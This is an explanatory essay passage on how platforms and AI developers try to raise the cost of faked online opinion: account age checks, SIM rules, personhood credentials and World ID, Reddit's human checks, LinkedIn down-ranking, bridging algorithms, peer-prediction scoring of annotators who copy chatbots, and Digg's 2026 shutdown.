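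A faker can get round the age check by buying an old account. The median asking price was $157 in the 2024 survey of marketplaces. The fox8 bots mostly used accounts over seven years old. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes, such as a quiet hobby account that starts posting coordinated political messages after six years, but didn't test this. A patient operator can also register accounts now and leave them unused until they are old enough.

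Reddit introduced a setting that lets people hide their past posts, which makes an account's history harder for other users to check, though Reddit's own systems can still access the posts. According to PPC Land (2026), moderators reported in January 2025 that bot farms were using the setting. One moderator proposed allowing only accounts at least a year old to hide their history, to make bot farming more expensive. But the setting also protects people who don't want strangers reading everything they have written, and newcomers would lose that protection under the proposal.

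### Phone numbers and paid badges

Governments can raise the price of new accounts by regulating SIM cards, since fake verifications cost far more in countries with expensive SIMs or photo ID rules. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that sellers use to receive verification codes. The University of Cambridge researchers say their price index can track the law's effect once it is in force.

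Sellers can adapt to bans. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The Cambridge researchers suggest that platforms show each account's country of origin, as X does. This would make foreign numbers less useful for faking local opinion, but many of the sellers the researchers studied offer ways to get round such labels. Smaller sellers also trade in existing accounts, which have already passed the phone check.

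Photo ID rules burden people without identity documents and people with good reason to keep their government from linking a phone number to their name.

A payment is simpler to collect, but it doesn't limit how many accounts one person can have. In Katyal's data, only about 1% of bots had a verified badge. X began selling badges in late 2022, so a badge now mainly shows that somebody paid. The fee can deter a student more than a company that expects to earn it back. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists phone numbers and payments among the checks that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or compromise their privacy.

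### Proof of personhood

Adler and colleagues' alternative is the personhood credential. It is a form of proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to one distinct human, ideally without revealing who. An issuer must give each person at most one credential. The holder must be able to use it under a different pseudonym on each service, without anyone being able to connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

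Suppose the recruiter's local government checks her tax number and gives her a credential, which her phone stores as a secret code. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the code with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum rejects it. On a dating site, the same code produces a different pseudonym, so the two companies can't tell that they have the same user.

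The forum can also make a ban last, because a banned user can't return under a new pseudonym. With phone verification, she could return just by getting another number.

The credential Adler and colleagues propose relies on AI's inability to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. The issuer therefore needs an offline step, such as meeting applicants or checking a document. The credential doesn't have to involve biometrics, and several organisations could issue it. But if a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts.

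### World ID

The best-known working system uses biometrics. World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises. World then checks that the person hasn't enrolled before and issues a World ID. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

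Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes a version that became available to Zoom's business customers in October. It compares the Orb's photograph of the user's face with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the user's picture. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. World also offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. World's early partners include investment firms that had bought the project's cryptocurrency, directly or through a related company, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

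Regulators have objected to World giving cryptocurrency to people who had their eyes scanned. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that this had induced people to consent and ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion that October and ordered the project to stop. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had objected to the data collection itself in 2024, calling it "unnecessary and excessive".

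World's product chief says people don't have to give their photographs to anyone at the company and points to its open-source code. According to Torpey, a signed copy of the Orb's photograph stays on the user's phone. That answers part of the privacy objection, but it doesn't ensure that people consent freely. An employee whose boss has put an Orb in the office may find it harder to refuse than someone who was offered cryptocurrency.

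Privacy also depends on whether the system keeps pseudonyms separate in practice. If an issuer could connect a credential to everything its holder wrote, it would have a record of her opinions that few governments have ever had. Exclusion can be just as serious. Someone without a tax number, a smartphone or a nearby issuer may be unable to get a credential, and if most platforms require one, an issuer that wrongly rejects her shuts her out of all those platforms. Adler and colleagues say that access, free expression, the power of issuers, and attacks and errors need careful management.

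### What a verified human can still fake

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that she wrote or even read the comments. She can rent out her account or let software run it. The trade in accounts for AI training work suggests that some people would, even though Outlier says it verifies every contributor. World's difficulties in Kenya and the Philippines also suggest that a modest payment can persuade some people to enrol.

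As a made-up example, suppose people will rent out a verified account for $10 a month, over a hundred times the price of the fake Facebook account from Riga. Someone who posts 300 comments a month from it pays only 3.3 cents a comment for the account, not much more than the 2.6 cents in the earlier worked example. If the platform limits each person to one comment a day, the cost rises to 33 cents a comment, closer to what a paid writer used to cost.

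Much of a credential's value therefore comes from the limits it lets a platform enforce. A faker who could otherwise escape a daily limit by opening more accounts has to find another person with a credential. The limit would also restrict honest people who enjoy long discussions. A permanent ban also makes it riskier for people to rent out their accounts, unless they don't use the platform themselves.

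In March 2026 Reddit announced human checks for accounts that show signs of automation. The checks will be rare, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The checks began with methods such as Face ID and passkeys, which require a person to unlock a device. A passkey is evidence that a person was present, PPC Land explains, but one person can use it for many accounts. Reddit also named World ID as an example of a service that can tell individuals apart. Reddit wants outside companies to do such checks without telling it who the user is or learning her username, Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports.

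Reddit deliberately left AI-written text out of the policy, although individual forums can still ban it. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company's concern is whether a human is behind the account. The Polish engineer could therefore use a chatbot to correct her English, but someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply to every post he sees could also pass the check.

Many Reddit users objected even to this limited plan. Some said they would leave if Reddit required identity documents. One said she lost her Instagram account when the company mistook her for a bot, and couldn't recover it even by sending videos of herself. Others worried that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots to force them through a check. That worry is reasonable, because Reddit plans to use such reports as evidence.

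### Ranking suspected fakes lower

LinkedIn's measure from November 2026 moves suspected AI comments down the default order, so fewer people see them, but it doesn't make fake comments harder to post. Hutchinson reports that LinkedIn also began notifying authors only about comments it considers high-quality.

Views of suspected comments fell by more than 20% in LinkedIn's tests. If a faker gets a fifth fewer views for the same money, each view costs 25% more. That has the same effect as raising the cost of a machine-written comment in the earlier example from 3.6 cents to 4.5 cents. Halving the views would be equivalent to a cost of 7.2 cents, still far below the 59 cents for a paid writer's comment.

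The change to notifications could matter more, because an author who isn't notified of a fake comment is less likely to reply and add to the post's engagement. But if suspected comments still count towards the post's ranking, someone who buys comments to promote the post loses little when those comments sink to the bottom.

LinkedIn's figure leaves out views of any machine-written comments the company fails to recognise. Fakers can also change the style of their comments until fewer get flagged. An honest user such as the Polish engineer would keep her comment but might never find out why nobody had answered it.

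### Requiring agreement across groups

Bridging methods rank an item highly only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. X uses one for Community Notes, the short explanations that users write to add context to posts. It shows a new note only if people whose ratings of earlier notes differed find it helpful.

A simplified bridging score is the lower of the approval rates in two groups. Suppose 100 people in each group rate a post, and 60% of the first group and 20% of the second approve. Overall approval is 40% and the bridging score is 20%. If a faker adds 50 approving accounts that resemble the first group, overall approval rises to 52%, but the bridging score stays at 20%.

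He does better if his accounts pass as members of the second group. Approval in that group then rises from 20% to 47%, and so does the bridging score. Each account needs a history of rating things as that group does. If that takes 100 ratings per account, all 50 accounts need 5,000 clicks, which would cost about $22 at the 2020 resale price of Facebook likes. Bridging therefore brings back the cost of building a plausible history, but that history may consist of clicks, which were never expensive to fake.

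Bridging can also make it easier to suppress something, because a faker needs to infiltrate only one group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 accounts, and the platform shows a note only if at least 50% of each group approves. An accurate note has 70% approval in one group and 60% in the other. If a faker adds 50 disapproving accounts to the second group, approval there falls to 40% and the note disappears. With ordinary voting it would have stayed up, because overall approval would still be 52%.

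These numbers are invented, and a real system can use many more groups, discount new raters or look for accounts that always vote together. The burden on honest users is harder to remove. If a post about a problem that affects only one group bores everyone else, a bridging method will rank it low, however useful it is to that group.

### Paying for independent answers

AI developers can make copying a chatbot's answers less profitable by changing how they pay annotators. They often can't check an answer directly, because they are paying for the annotator's opinion. One method, peer prediction, pays annotators for answers that help predict other annotators' answers to the same questions.

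Paying for agreement alone doesn't work. If only 5% of messages are toxic, an annotator who labels everything "not toxic" without reading it will agree with careful colleagues most of the time. A common method therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement between answers to different questions

The lazy annotator agrees with a colleague equally often in both cases, so her score is zero. A careful annotator scores above zero because her answers depend on the question.

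This stops working when several annotators copy the same chatbot, because copied answers also depend on the question. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for answers a model could have supplied. The developer asks a chatbot the same questions, then calculates the agreement to subtract using only pairs of different questions that the chatbot answered the same way.

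For example, suppose annotators choose between answers A and B, and most people prefer A on half of the questions and B on the other half. A careful annotator picks the popular answer 80% of the time, and a chatbot picks it 75% of the time. Neither is more or less likely to depart from the popular answer when the other does.

| Pair of annotators | Usual score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 68 − 50 = 18 | 68 − 54.5 = 13.5 |
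| One careful, one copying the chatbot | 65 − 50 = 15 | 65 − 65 = 0 |
| Both copying the chatbot | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 |

Under the usual score, two copiers earn almost three times as much as two careful annotators, and an annotator does better by copying once about 8% of her colleagues do it. Under the adjusted score, she earns nothing by copying because her answers contain no information beyond the chatbot's. Careful annotators still earn 13.5 because they agree with each other in ways that the chatbot's answers don't predict.

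Real chatbots don't give the same answer every time, so the adjustment can't remove all the agreement between copiers. Zhang and colleagues checked this with five models and found that people's answers were still more closely related to each other than to a model's, provided the developer used the same model as the copiers. A developer that doesn't know which model they used can calculate the score with several and take the lowest.

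They then tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters and measured how well each method separated the two groups. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, the adjusted score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four older methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the adjusted score's AUC was 0.77 or less, while the older methods could do worse than guessing. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the adjusted score beat the best older method by only one or two points.

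An AUC of 0.85 still means that a randomly chosen cheater outscores a randomly chosen real annotator 15% of the time. Some of those real annotators may also have cheated, since the researchers assumed the original data were honest. But a developer that dismissed everyone with a low score would lose some good annotators.

The study tested the score as a detector and didn't base anyone's pay on it, so it doesn't show how annotators would respond if their pay depended on it. A determined cheater could form her own opinion and then mix it with a chatbot's to raise her score, though that takes most of the effort she wanted to avoid. The study also used old models. If a current model predicts people's preferences much better than GPT-4 did, careful annotators will have less to add, and the gap between their scores and a copier's will shrink. Where models have become better than people, any agreement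 among annotators that a model doesn't predict might come from shared mistakes.

The method penalizes honest annotators most when their tastes are unusual. Someone whose preferences are unrelated to everyone else's scores zero, the same as a copier. A developer that wants to learn about minority opinions would have to compare people within smaller groups, which requires more annotators.

Social platforms can't easily use peer prediction for likes and comments because users choose what they react to, and most posts never reach the same set of people. An AI developer, by contrast, can assign the same questions to several people.

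### Digg and Reddit in 2026

Digg, a site where users voted on links, reopened as an open beta in January 2026 and shut down two months later because it couldn't trust its votes. Justin Mezzell, its chief executive at the time, said that bots had made the votes and comments untrustworthy, according to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*. The company had tried to stop the bots by banning thousands of accounts and using both its own tools and outside ones.

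In his letter to users, quoted by 9to5Mac, Mezzell wrote that spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. A fake vote on Digg could therefore also help a website in search results. The new site was also unusually exposed because even its real users had no long history there, so it couldn't compare a suspicious account with years of ordinary behaviour.

Bots may not be the whole explanation. Mezzell also conceded that offering Digg as an alternative to existing social networks wasn't enough, and a company may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest. But few companies would volunteer that their main product was untrustworthy.

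Digg returned in May as a site that collects news about AI. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, chosen through their connections on X. Creating a thousand bot accounts wouldn't help someone influence this list, because he would have to get the attention of the people on it or get onto it himself. This protection works by ignoring almost everyone, so a reader with a good eye for news but no following on X has no say. Digg also now depends on X, where those 1,000 people may see posts that fake engagement has promoted.

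Reddit, which has kept its votes, announced in October that people would have to log in to read the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) attributes the change largely to unauthorised scraping and automated traffic. Requiring a login to read does little about fake votes, because voting already required an account.
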